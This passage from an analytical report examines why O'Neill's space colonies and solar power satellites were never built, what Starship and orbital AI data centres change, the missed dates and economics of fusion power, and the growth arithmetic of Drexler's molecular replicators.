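According to an appendix that the National Space Society also hosts, the labour needed for each power satellite would fall along an 80 per cent learning curve, dropping by a fifth with every doubling of the number built. Aircraft manufacturers had recorded that rate, but in factories with air, gravity and nearby suppliers.

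The same appendix gives the cash flow year by year, with spending exceeding income in each of the first 27 years. The annual deficits add up to $365 billion, more than nine times the cost of Apollo, and even without interest the project does not break even until year 36. These figures illustrate Szabo's product desert. Over 70 years, with future sums discounted at 10 per cent a year, benefits exceed costs by 2 per cent, so a cost overrun of 3 per cent would have wiped out the gain.

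O'Neill's faster schedule gave a better benefit-to-cost ratio, 2.7 to 1, but he told Congress that the result was "sharply sensitive" to speed and interest rates. At 13 per cent interest the ratio fell to about one, and he thought stretching out the programme would be disastrous. American interest rates rose above 13 per cent in the early 1980s, though inflation accounted for much of that.

### Why the material had to come from the Moon

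Launch costs explain why O'Neill didn't propose building the satellites on Earth and launching them, as engineers at Boeing and the consultancy Arthur D. Little already had. The Ames group expected a solar power plant in space to weigh 14 tonnes per megawatt, or 14 kilograms per kilowatt. At $200 a kilogram, lifting one kilowatt of plant to low orbit would cost $2,800. O'Neill planned to sell electricity at 1.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, so a kilowatt running 95 per cent of the time would earn about $125 a year. Interest at 10 per cent on the launch bill alone would be $280 a year, more than twice that income. If launching cost ten times as much, the bill would be $28,000 and the annual interest $2,800.

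A lighter power plant could be viable at a higher launch price. Boeing's concept needed a plant of 5 kilograms per kilowatt and a launch price of $77 a kilogram to be viable. Arthur D. Little's would be viable at $220 a kilogram, but only if the plant weighed just 0.8 kilograms per kilowatt. O'Neill judged the economics "only marginal" even with the lightest plants and lowest launch prices that seemed attainable.

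The energy gain from putting solar panels in space was also smaller than it looked. O'Neill wrote that a square metre in space receives ten times as much solar energy in a year as one in the sunniest parts of Arizona or New Mexico. Sunlight in space delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre all the time, while a desert near the equator averages about 0.3, so the real advantage over a good desert site is between four and five times. Sending the power down as microwaves then loses about half of it (tests had shown an efficiency of 54 per cent), which leaves roughly twice as much power as a desert panel produces. A panel in orbit can therefore cost about twice as much as one in the desert before the desert panel becomes the better investment, and the extra money has to cover launch, transmitters, receiving antennas, radiation damage and the wages of people who work in space. Power from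 orbit also arrives at night, which makes it more valuable than the ratio suggests, but not by enough to justify costs ten or a hundred times higher.

Using lunar material was supposed to avoid most of the cost of launching from Earth. Escape velocity is about 2.4 kilometres per second from the Moon and 11.2 from the Earth. Because energy increases with the square of speed, a kilogram needs only about a twentieth as much energy to leave the Moon. The Moon also has no air to slow the payload, and the Apollo samples showed that its soil is about 40 per cent oxygen and more than 30 per cent metals. With nearly all their mass coming from the Moon, O'Neill's satellites could weigh 10 to 15 kilograms per kilowatt and still pay, even if the remainder cost $940 a kilogram to bring from Earth.

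But this replaced a transport problem with an industrial one. The Ames group's plan for a single colony required a mine shipping 1.2 million tonnes a year, two nuclear power stations on the Moon, two mass drivers, four catchers, and a 10,800-tonne plant at L5 producing 90,000 tonnes of aluminium a year. The requirements grew with closer study. In 1974 O'Neill had expected to bring 10,000 tonnes from Earth, whereas the Ames schedule called for sending about 157,000 tonnes to low orbit, not counting propellant for the onward journeys. The Ames design also included a 10-million-tonne shield against cosmic rays, twenty times as heavy as the structure inside it.

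O'Neill assumed that workers in space would each produce 13 to 25 tons a year, about as much as workers in heavy industry on Earth. Workers on Earth are productive partly because millions of other people make their tools, spare parts and chemicals in specialised factories. A town of 10,000 in space would have had to make most of these things itself or pay to import them. If that alone halved its productivity, it would cancel the twofold gain from sunlight.

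### Why nobody built it

The historian W. Patrick McCray made O'Neill a central figure of *The Visioneers* (2013). McCray uses the word "visioneers" for people who combine a vision of a whole future society with detailed engineering and a campaign to win support for it. He places O'Neill's calculations in the context of NASA's promises of cheap, routine shuttle flights and the argument over *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report which warned that a growing population would run short of resources. O'Neill and the Ames group did their sums correctly, but many of the inputs reflected the early 1970s' hopes for cheap spaceflight and fears of scarcity.

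| | Assumption in the 1970s | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a shuttle flight (1975 dollars) | About $13 million | About $370 million, averaged over the whole programme |
| Flights | About 3,000 by heavy-lift rockets in six years | The shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years; nobody built the heavy-lift rocket |
| Mass of a space station per worker | 5 tonnes | About 60 tonnes on the International Space Station, which is also a laboratory |
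| Growth in American electricity use | 5 per cent a year | Less than 2 per cent a year from 1976 to 2020 |

Launch cost alone would have been enough to stop the plan. The shuttle turned out nearly thirty times as expensive as the Ames group had assumed. In *Economics on the Space Frontier*, Woodcock, a director in Boeing's space station programme, put the cost of flying one person to low orbit at "far more than a million dollars". The Space Review later repriced Island One with realistic launch costs and got $1.5 trillion to $10 trillion, or $1 trillion to $6 trillion on more favourable assumptions about reaching the Moon. O'Neill responded to the problem in a 1978 paper, reprinted in the Space Studies Institute's *SSI Newsletters* (1995), by looking for a start small enough for the rockets of the time, after which manufacturing in space would grow by itself. Over several studies his team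 cut the initial equipment to about 6,500 tonnes, or 250 shuttle launches. People in 1976 expected that many launches to take about five years, but at the rate the shuttle actually flew they would have taken more than fifty.

The project also depended on government money. O'Neill's advisers from utilities and investment firms told him that private investors would stay away until the risk was close to zero, so governments would have to pay at least until a pilot satellite was delivering power. He thought five or six nations or groups of nations could afford it, but in practice he depended on the United States. Congress had paid for Apollo to beat a rival, and no rival was building colonies. O'Neill complained to the subcommittee that NASA had orders to plan for flat or falling budgets and "to bring up no surprises". In 1977 Senator William Proxmire, who oversaw NASA's budget, promised "not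 a penny for this nutty fantasy". In 1981 a National Research Council committee advised the government not to fund the development of solar power satellites for the next ten years.

Proxmire's opposition was an institutional constraint, but even a more sympathetic senator would have had to consider that there were better ways to invest in cheap electricity. From 1948 to 2018 the federal government spent about $29 billion on renewable energy research, a small fraction of the price of one colony, and the cost of solar panels on Earth fell by more than 99 per cent after the mid-1970s. O'Neill took most rival energy sources seriously and listed their faults, but he was dismissive of fusion. He supported research on it for "the off-chance" that it might one day compete with his satellites.

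The demand forecast was also wrong. It assumed growth of 5 per cent a year, which would have multiplied American electricity use more than eightfold between 1976 and 2020, but use only roughly doubled. Counting 1976 as the first year, as in the appendix on cash flow, the Ames group planned to have 263 satellites of 10 gigawatts each in service by 2020, a third of them for foreign customers. The American share alone would have exceeded the combined capacity of all the country's power stations. Even free launches might not have saved the plan, because there would have been too few customers for that much power and the satellites would have had to undercut plants on the ground that kept getting cheaper.

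The remaining question was whether people could live there. The Ames group acknowledged "critical gaps" in knowledge of human physiology and closed ecological systems, but it set aside only $1.6 billion, less than 1 per cent of the budget, for research on these and on materials. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a glasshouse complex in Arizona. Over sixteen months the oxygen fell from 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent, and the managers had to pump more in. Soil microbes were using up the oxygen, and the concrete was absorbing the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off.

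Gaps in biological knowledge can also change the engineering. To simulate Earth's gravity g while turning once every T seconds, a colony needs a radius of g(T/2π)². O'Neill's smallest colony had a radius of 100 metres and turned about three times a minute. That rate might make people dizzy or sick, especially those who commuted each day between spinning and weightless areas. If the safe limit is one turn a minute, the radius must be about 890 metres. Physics allows both designs, but their costs differ enormously, and only long experiments on people could show whether they could live in the smaller one. These gaps probably did not decide the outcome, because the plan was never funded to the stage where they would have mattered.

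### Starship

Launch has changed the most. The Ames group's $200 and $440 a kilogram are about $1,200 and $2,700 in today's money. The Falcon rockets of SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, now cost about $2,000 to $4,000 a kilogram at list prices and with full loads. Launch prices have therefore come close to what the group expected of the shuttle, about half a century later. SpaceX got there in steps that each earned money before the next was ready, a route that O'Neill's plan lacked. NASA paid it to carry cargo, satellite operators bought launches, and the company then became its own biggest customer by launching satellites for Starlink, its paid internet service.

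Starship, its much larger successor, is supposed to cut the price again by reusing both stages. Foust (2026), in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, describes its fourteenth test flight on 28 September 2026, the first to enter orbit. One of the ship's six engines shut down early, but the ship released 26 working Starlink satellites before controllers ended the flight after less than two orbits. On the next flight, SpaceX hoped to recover both stages for the first time. Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026) reports that SpaceX called off the booster catch over safety concerns and sent the booster down offshore. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that the launch tower caught the upper stage on 14 November after 22.5 hours. Musk's target for "full reusability with rapid reflight" is 2027. The price of a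 Starship launch will depend on how much work each vehicle needs between flights, since refurbishment was a large part of why the shuttle, which was also reusable, was so expensive.

Musk's dates for Mars have slipped much as O'Neill's would have. In June 2016 he said that SpaceX should be able to launch people in 2024, to arrive in 2025. Ten years after he unveiled Starship, the rocket "still has major capabilities to demonstrate" before complete missions to the Moon and Mars (Jones, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*). In July 2026 Musk expected people to go to Mars in five to seven years (Jin, 2026, *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе*). By December he hoped for an uncrewed landing in five or six years (Коммерсантъ, 2026, *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет*).

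By then Mars was no longer the first goal. In February 2026 Musk shifted SpaceX's focus to building a city on the Moon, which he thought could take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. Hi-News.ru's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that SpaceX was aiming for an uncrewed Moon landing in March 2027. In December Musk expected Starship to land there in late 2028. If both dates refer to the first landing, it slipped by about 21 months between February and December.

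The change of target from Mars to the Moon makes sense for SpaceX, which develops its ships by flying them and learning from the failures. The Earth overtakes Mars once every 780 days, and ships leave around then to save fuel, so SpaceX would get about five attempts in a decade. A ship can leave for the Moon in almost any week and arrive within days. NASA is also paying SpaceX to develop a lunar lander for astronauts.

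Solar power in orbit also has a new use, running data centres for AI. Zimmerman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*, in the *New York Post*, that Musk has applied to launch 100,000 satellites that would supply computing for AI. Foust notes that SpaceX's orbital data centres depend on Starship. A data centre in orbit uses its electricity on the spot and sends down only data, so it avoids the microwave link that halved O'Neill's advantage. Its customers may also tolerate higher launch prices, because a kilowatt of AI servers costs tens of thousands of dollars.

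That same figure weakens the argument for moving data centres into orbit. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt on Earth costs about $500 a year to run, so even free electricity would save little compared with the price of the chips. Computers in a vacuum can also shed heat only by radiation. A flat panel at 27°C radiates about 800 watts per square metre from its two faces, so each megawatt of computing would need some 1,200 square metres of radiator. Orbital data centres probably make sense only if institutional constraints on Earth make land, grid connections and permits so hard to get that companies will pay a good deal to avoid needing them.

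In February 2026, when SpaceX took over his AI company xAI, Musk revived the idea of the mass driver by proposing factories on the Moon that would make such satellites and launch them electromagnetically. This is close to O'Neill's plan, except that the satellites would supply computing instead of electricity, and it has the same difficulty of moving a whole supply chain off the Earth. A buyer is easier to find than it was, since a company with large revenues of its own can begin without a vote in Congress. Competition from the ground is much stronger than in 1975, because solar panels are cheap and factories are larger and more specialised.

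The least progress has been in learning how to keep a town's population alive in space. The International Space Station now recovers about 98 per cent of its water, but nearly all its food still comes from Earth, and no one has spent more than about three days in the Moon's gravity. Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, told the *New York Post* that robots would build the settlement before people arrived. That would only postpone the biological questions. The Ames group spread its research budget over ten years, which is longer than Musk allows for building the whole city.

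## Fusion power: seventy years of forecast dates

O'Neill's colonies were never built because nobody paid for them. Governments, by contrast, have funded research on fusion power since the early 1950s, and private investors have added billions of dollars in recent years. Fusion is clearly physically possible, because it powers the Sun and hydrogen bombs have released its energy on Earth since 1952. Scientists, governments and companies have been forecasting dates for fusion power for some seventy years, but no fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

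### From hot plasma to electricity someone will buy

Most designs fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which in practice requires a temperature above 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of free nuclei and electrons, and it cools at once if it touches a wall. In a tokamak, the most common type of fusion machine, magnets hold the plasma in a ring away from the walls. Laser machines crush a pellet of fuel so fast that part of it fuses before it flies apart.

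The first task is to keep the heat from leaking away too quickly. John Lawson, an engineer at Britain's Harwell laboratory, worked out the original version of the condition in 1955. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T their temperature, and τ the confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. Near the best temperatures, fusion heats each cubic metre at a rate of about k(nT)², where k is a constant, and heat escapes at a rate of 3nT/τ. The two balance when

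nTτ = 3/k ≈ 3 × 10²¹

with T in kiloelectronvolts, each about 11.6 million degrees. Physicists call nTτ the triple product. A tokamak could reach the threshold with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre (air has about 250,000 times as many molecules) at 174 million degrees, if it held its heat for two seconds.

Below the threshold, heaters have to keep supplying energy to the plasma. The second task is to get the gain, Q, above one. Q is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the plasma.

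The third is to produce more electricity than the whole plant draws. Suppose the heaters deliver 40 per cent of the electricity they use to the plasma, and the turbines turn 40 per cent of the heat they receive into electricity. Each megawatt of plasma heating then takes 2.5 megawatts of electricity, and the turbines generate 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts in return. The plant breaks even at a Q of about 5, not counting the electricity used by its pumps and refrigerators. To have much power to sell, it needs a Q well above 10.

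The last task is to sell that power at a price that repays the cost of the plant. The first three tasks belong to the demonstration step on the ladder from physical possibility to common use, and only this one belongs to the affordability step.

### One laser shot, three gains

On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, became the first fusion facility to reach a Q above one. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) gives the figures. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, a small metal cylinder with a fuel capsule inside, and fusion released 3.15 megajoules. Only about 0.25 megajoules reached the capsule itself, and firing the lasers took about 300 megajoules from the grid. The gain was therefore about 12 relative to the energy that reached the capsule, 1.5 relative to the energy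 delivered to the target, and 0.01 relative to the energy drawn from the grid.

Only the last of these tests matters to an electricity company, but some people spoke as if NIF had passed it too. The Department of Energy's *DOE National Laboratory Makes History by Achieving Fusion Ignition* quotes Senator Charles Schumer as saying the result "puts us on the precipice of a future no longer reliant on fossil fuels". Gizmodo's *Record-Breaking Fusion Lab More Than Doubles Its 2022 Energy Breakthrough* calls NIF the only fusion experiment that "actually gives back more energy than it takes in".

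The scientists were more careful. At the press conference, one of them volunteered the figure of 300 megajoules and explained that the laser had not been designed to be efficient (Rev, 2022). The laboratory's director, Kim Budil, called laser fusion energy "very distant", according to AIP's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*. The trade magazine *Buildings* quotes her estimate that "a few decades of research" could put people in a position to build a power plant.

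Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, reports a later record, set on 7 April 2025, of 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13. If the lasers again drew about 300 megajoules, the shot released about 3 per cent of the energy NIF took from the grid. With turbines that convert 40 per cent of heat to electricity, NIF would need a gain of about 360 to generate as much electricity as it uses. A laser that was 10 per cent efficient would lower the required gain to 25, but a power plant would also have to fire several times a second, and NIF fires about once a day.

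Debris has since damaged the optics, and the laboratory has temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. In April 2026 the government approved an upgrade that should raise the maximum to 2.6 megajoules and make yields above 30 megajoules possible. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade* (2026) justifies the project by its value to the nuclear weapons stockpile. Weapons research has always been NIF's main purpose, which probably explains why the facility survived after missing its first target date for ignition, 2012. A facility built only to develop electricity generation might well have closed. But a funder interested in weapons data has little reason to pay for an efficient laser or a cheap fuel capsule.

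### The forecasts

| Forecast | Date given | Outcome or latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha, 1955: a method of releasing fusion energy under control | By 1975 | A tokamak first produced more than a megawatt of fusion power in 1991 |
| US programme plan, 1976: a demonstration power plant | 1990 to 2005, depending on the budget | Nobody has built one |
| NIF: ignition | 2012 | December 2022 |
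| ITER, 2006: first plasma | 2016 | Moved to 2019, then 2025; in 2024 the managers proposed starting research in 2034 |
| ITER, 2010: first deuterium–tritium operation | 2027 | 2039 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2021: the SPARC tokamak in operation | 2025 | About 80 per cent complete in August 2026 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems: the ARC plant on the grid | Early 2030s | Unchanged |
| Helion, 2021: net electricity from the Polaris prototype | 2024 | Not achieved; the company has reworded the goal |
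| Helion, 2023: 50 megawatts for Microsoft | 2028 | Full power by the end of 2030 |

Every date in the table that has already passed did so without the promised result, though all the dates in the 1976 plan depended on budgets that Congress never approved. These are prominent forecasts, not a random sample, and they concern different tasks. Bhabha, an Indian physicist presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, promised only "a method", and a generous scorer could argue that the small bursts of fusion in the tokamaks of the 1970s were enough. But he also said that this would solve the world's energy problems for ever, which was a forecast about the top of the ladder.

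ITER is a tokamak that seven members, including the European Union, the United States and China, are building in southern France. They want it to release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, but it will not generate electricity. In 2006 its first plasma was expected in 2016, but by 2024 the start of research was not expected until 2034.

Helion, a Washington state company whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, has moved its dates in less obvious ways. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company removed from its website a forecast that Orion, its first power plant, would be producing electricity by 2028. Helion now says on the site that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year, but doesn't define the phrase. It has also changed the goal for Polaris from producing net electricity, meaning more than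 the machine consumes, to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which any measurable amount would satisfy. Helion says it made this change because "net electricity" was not well defined. *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that by November the company was aiming for full power by the end of 2030.

### Was it the money?

Fusion researchers often say that their dates depended on funding they never received. The best evidence for this is the plan that the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy, published in July 1976. The planners set out five levels of spending. They expected a demonstration plant in 1990 at the highest level, the "maximum effective effort", and in 1993, 1998 and 2005 at the next three. They gave no date for the lowest, at which spending stayed level.

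In 1980 Congress passed a law that set a target of a demonstration plant by the turn of the century and called for doubling the fusion budget, after inflation, within seven years. By 1987 the budget had instead fallen by about a quarter. Between 1984 and 1997 it went from about $470 million to about $230 million, a drop of two-thirds after inflation. The cuts also led the government to shut down MFTF-B, a $372 million machine at Livermore finished in 1986, without running a single experiment on it.

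The funding that the four dates in the 1976 plan depended on did not come, so the outcome neither confirms nor refutes them. Budgets stayed level or fell, which roughly met the condition of the plan's lowest option, and no plant appeared, as that option had forecast. A reader in 1976 who wanted to know whether there would be a fusion plant by 1998 needed to know both how likely the funding was and how likely success was with it. If those probabilities were, say, 20 per cent and 50 per cent, the answer was 10 per cent. Anyone who gave an unconditional date was therefore implicitly forecasting the votes of Congress. The missing money was a failure of social feasibility. Fusion had no urgent customer once oil prices fell in the 1980s, and Congress could see that coal, gas and fission plants already worked.

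### Or was it the engineering?

The other explanation is that fusion was harder than the forecasters thought. We can test this by looking at machines that did get their funding.

The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which the government approved in the mid-1970s, was meant to reach a Q of one. It ran from 1982 to 1997 and reached about 0.3. The Joint European Torus in England, a larger machine, reached 0.67 in 1997. One reason for the shortfall was that a tokamak's plasma loses heat faster when it is heated more strongly, which physicists discovered in the early 1980s and the 1976 planners could not have known. In 1982 a German team found a partial solution. Above a certain heating power, the plasma switches to a calmer state, called the H-mode, and holds its heat about twice as long. Physicists have used the H-mode ever since, but Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve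 a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* that a team in Lausanne has only now found a reliable way to predict how much power is needed to reach it.

The history of the triple product fits both explanations. It rose about ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, doubling roughly every two years. In 1996 the Japanese tokamak JT-60U reached about half the threshold for a self-heating plasma, and no tokamak has clearly beaten it since. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) updates the record of these results and adds a chart of energy gain by date, on which NIF's shots are highest. Tokamak progress stalled just as American budgets hit bottom, which suggests that lack of money was the cause. But it also stalled when the next improvement required a much bigger machine. With the magnets of the time, the main way to hold heat longer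 was to make the plasma larger, and ITER's has about ten times the volume of the European machine's. For this engineering reason, each doubling had become far more expensive than the last.

ITER distinguishes the two explanations better, because its members kept paying as the estimated construction cost rose from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion, and the dates still slipped. In 2022, for example, the builders found that steel sections of the vacuum vessel did not fit together within tolerance and that cooling pipes had cracked. Repairs took years. Part of the trouble was institutional. The members contribute most of their share as components so that their own industries gain experience, which means factories on different continents have to make parts that match to within millimetres. NIF's ten-year delay distinguishes the explanations even more clearly. Its laser was ready in 2009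 but did not ignite the fuel, because the capsules imploded less evenly than the builders' simulations had predicted.

The 1976 dates would therefore probably have slipped even with full funding, perhaps by a decade or more. I would guess the money would have bought something like ITER around the turn of the century, still far from a power plant.

Researchers have hardly begun to test two further problems at scale. One is damage to the reactor's inner wall. Neutrons from the fusion of deuterium and tritium knock atoms in the steel out of place, many times over in a few years. No existing facility can expose samples to enough neutrons of that energy to show how long a wall would last.

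The second problem is the supply of tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 55 kilograms in a year of continuous running. The world's civil stock, most of it a by-product of Canadian fission reactors, is around 25 to 30 kilograms. A plant must therefore make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when a neutron strikes it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and frees only one neutron. Some neutrons escape or are absorbed by other materials, so engineers have to add beryllium or lead to multiply the rest. Nobody has run a complete breeding system on a fusion machine. In July 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems joined LIBRTI, a British research programme on tritium breeding (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, *CFS named first international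 partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme*, 2026).

### Would anyone buy it?

Even if all of this works, most of the cost of fusion power would come from building the plant. Free fuel would save little compared with fission, where uranium contributes only about half a cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour and the plants are expensive anyway.

A 400-megawatt plant that runs 85 per cent of the time and sells power at $80 a megawatt-hour earns about $600 a year for each kilowatt of capacity. If staff, maintenance and replacement parts cost $150 of that, and lenders and owners need 9 per cent of the construction cost each year, a rough calculation shows that the builders can spend about $5,000 a kilowatt, or $2 billion in total. If the steel walls wear out so quickly that stopping to replace them limits the plant to running half the time, the builders can spend only about $900 million.

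Published cost estimates for fusion power vary widely, and many for early plants are above $100 a megawatt-hour. ARIES-AT, an American design study published in 2006, estimated about $50 a megawatt-hour in 1992 dollars, or roughly $110 today. That estimate was for the tenth plant of its kind and assumed advanced materials that nobody had yet qualified. In the United States in 2025, new solar and wind farms produced power for roughly $40 to $85 a megawatt-hour before subsidies, and new gas plants for about $50 to $110. The solar and wind figures leave out the cost of the batteries or backup they need, though batteries are getting cheaper.

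Fusion power might start expensive and become cheap as more plants are built. The speed depends on the experience rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. This rate tends to be high for small, identical factory products, and is above 20 per cent for solar panels. It tends to be low for large plants assembled on site, and could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent. Suppose the first 400-megawatt plant produces power at $150 a megawatt-hour and the price has to halve, which would require someone to buy the more expensive early plants. At an experience rate of 20 per cent, halving the price takes about 9 plants. At 8 per cent it takes about 320, and at 5 per cent nearly 12,000, with about half the combined capacity of all the world's power stations today.

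### Stronger magnets, private money and data centres

Optimists reply that the old record is a poor guide because the machines, the money and the customers have all changed.

There is a good case for small tokamaks with strong magnets. For a tokamak of a given size and shape, fusion power rises with about the fourth power of the magnetic field, as long as the plasma's pressure rises in proportion to the magnetic pressure. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, makes magnets from newer superconductors that can carry large currents in much stronger fields. The field in its SPARC tokamak can reach 12.2 tesla, against 5.3 for ITER, which in principle gives 28 times as much power per cubic metre. A small machine might then produce as much power as a giant one, and people can build small machines faster and learn from them sooner.

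In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, published by the company, Shankland (2026) says that CFS has tested 13 of the main magnets and found them nearly identical. Its engineers designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so it could fall well short and still exceed one. They also have two ways to get there, at full field without the H-mode or at a weaker field with it. This is the exploratory engineer's argument from margin, and I find it fairly convincing for a Q of one. It gives much weaker support to the article's further claim that such a result will "clear the path" for fusion to spread across the world's grids, because SPARC will make no electricity, and a short experiment cannot show that walls last or that a plant can breed its own tritium.

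SPARC was "about 80% complete" in August 2026, according to the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (Trabish, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, 2026). The company expected to start it within months, more than a year late, which is a short delay by the standards of fusion. In June the company had announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant in Virginia. ARC is intended to produce about 400 megawatts (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026).

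Helion's physics is more controversial, which leaves even the second rung of the ladder in dispute. The company plans to squeeze pulses of deuterium and helium-3 and draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma, without turbines. Neuhauser describes two papers from 2026 that question this plan. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and the German physicist Karl Lackner doubted that the fuel nuclei in a power plant could stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion answers that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool. A working Polaris would settle much of this, but Helion publishes less about its research than its competitors.

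Funding is less scarce than it was. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised $4 billion, which it says is about 30 per cent of all the capital raised by the fusion industry. That implies a total of around $13 billion, or about sixteen years of US government spending on fusion science at recent rates. Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*, reports that Helion's latest round reached $500 million in September, even as doubts grew about its date for supplying Microsoft. If lack of money was the main obstacle, that should become clear in the next few years. But private investors can leave after one bad result, and Helion is already asking Congress to extend a tax credit for clean manufacturing that begins to phase out in 2030.

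Licensing looks like a smaller obstacle for fusion than it was for fission. In 2023 American regulators decided to license fusion machines under the rules for radioactive materials instead of those for reactors. According to *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (Łysoń, 2026), Washington state granted Orion two licences in June 2026, one for radioactive materials and one for air emissions.

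The biggest change since 1976 may be that fusion now has customers who might pay for early, overpriced plants while the builders learn. Dina (2026), in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, attributes investors' enthusiasm to AI's demand for electricity. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Helion, and Google has agreed to buy half the output of the first ARC. Such buyers can afford an expensive first plant because they spend far more on servers than on electricity. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour instead of 6, a kilowatt of computing costs only about $800 more a year to run.

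It is unclear how many plants these buyers would support. A handful would be enough if costs fall as fast as they did for solar panels, but not if they fall as slowly as they usually do for large power stations. Data centres also need electricity now, so their owners are buying gas turbines, solar farms and batteries. A fusion plant that opens in the 2030s will have to compete with equipment they have already paid for.

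## Molecular nanotechnology: from published designs to the laboratory

Molecular nanotechnology is K. Eric Drexler's proposal to build large objects by placing molecules exactly where a design requires them. It is the only historical case in this report in which scientists have never agreed on whether the technology is physically possible. Everyone who argued about fusion dates, by contrast, agreed that fusion releases energy. People often confused the dispute over whether molecular nanotechnology was possible with another about how soon it might arrive.

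### Proteins, assemblers and factories

In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that machines could one day put atoms wherever a chemist wanted them, and called this "a development which I think cannot be avoided". Drexler proposed a route to such machines in *Molecular Engineering* (1981). Living cells already contain molecular machines made of protein, and he argued that if chemists learned to design new proteins, they could build machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions. Those machines would build better ones from tougher materials, and so on for several generations.

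*Engines of Creation* (1986) described the "assemblers" to which the route would lead. Each would be smaller than a bacterium and have a robotic arm that followed instructions on a molecular tape. Some, which Drexler called replicators, would also copy themselves. He imagined an operator filling a vat with assemblers and, in less than a day, lifting out a finished rocket engine over 90 per cent lighter than a metal one.

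By the time of *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler had dropped the swarms as needlessly complicated. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded to promote the field, describes the later design as a machine about the size of a microwave oven. Tiny devices inside it would join molecules into parts, and larger devices would join the parts into products. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the performance he expected. Each device would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, and carry out more than a million operations a second. The factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) and could double its productive capacity in the same time.

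A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, each performing about a million operations per second, to assemble a kilogram in 10,000 seconds. Nobody could build that many devices one at a time, so the scheme depends on machines that make more machines.

### Sixty-nine billion copies in ten hours

Drexler illustrated self-copying with a replicator whose parts came to less than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to leave a margin. He assumed that its arm could place a million atoms a second, because some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second. At that rate, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

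If only the original machine made copies, it would make 36 in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and ten hours allows 36 doublings:

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

Together these machines would weigh about 1.4 milligrams, roughly as much as two grains of sugar, but their total weight would reach a tonne about eight hours later.

The multiplication is right, but it assumes a steady supply of raw material. For the population to grow from half a tonne to a tonne, 500 kilograms of suitable chemicals must reach the machines in 17 minutes. By the same arithmetic, the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but Drexler himself remarked that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then.

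The machines must also get rid of heat. If making a kilogram of them released as much heat as burning a kilogram of wood, about 16 megajoules, the last doubling would give off 8 megawatts. Drexler estimated that a sheet of assemblers building a metre-thick slab in a day would produce enough heat to cook hundreds of steaks and might "fry the machinery". To avoid this, he proposed making small parts in many separate places and joining them afterwards.

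Errors could slow the growth further. Suppose a single misplaced atom ruins a copy. If the arm makes one mistake per billion placements, 37 per cent of the copies work, and ten hours yields about 80,000 machines instead of 69 billion. If it makes one mistake per 100 million, only about one copy in 22,000 works and the population hardly grows. Designers could add spare parts so that a machine survives some mistakes, but then each copy needs more atoms.

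The copying time is uncertain too. J. Storrs Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, estimated 28 hours per copy for a simple system. At that speed, 36 doublings take six weeks. Hall allowed 60 doublings, or 69 days, to reach a population that could make objects large enough to see.

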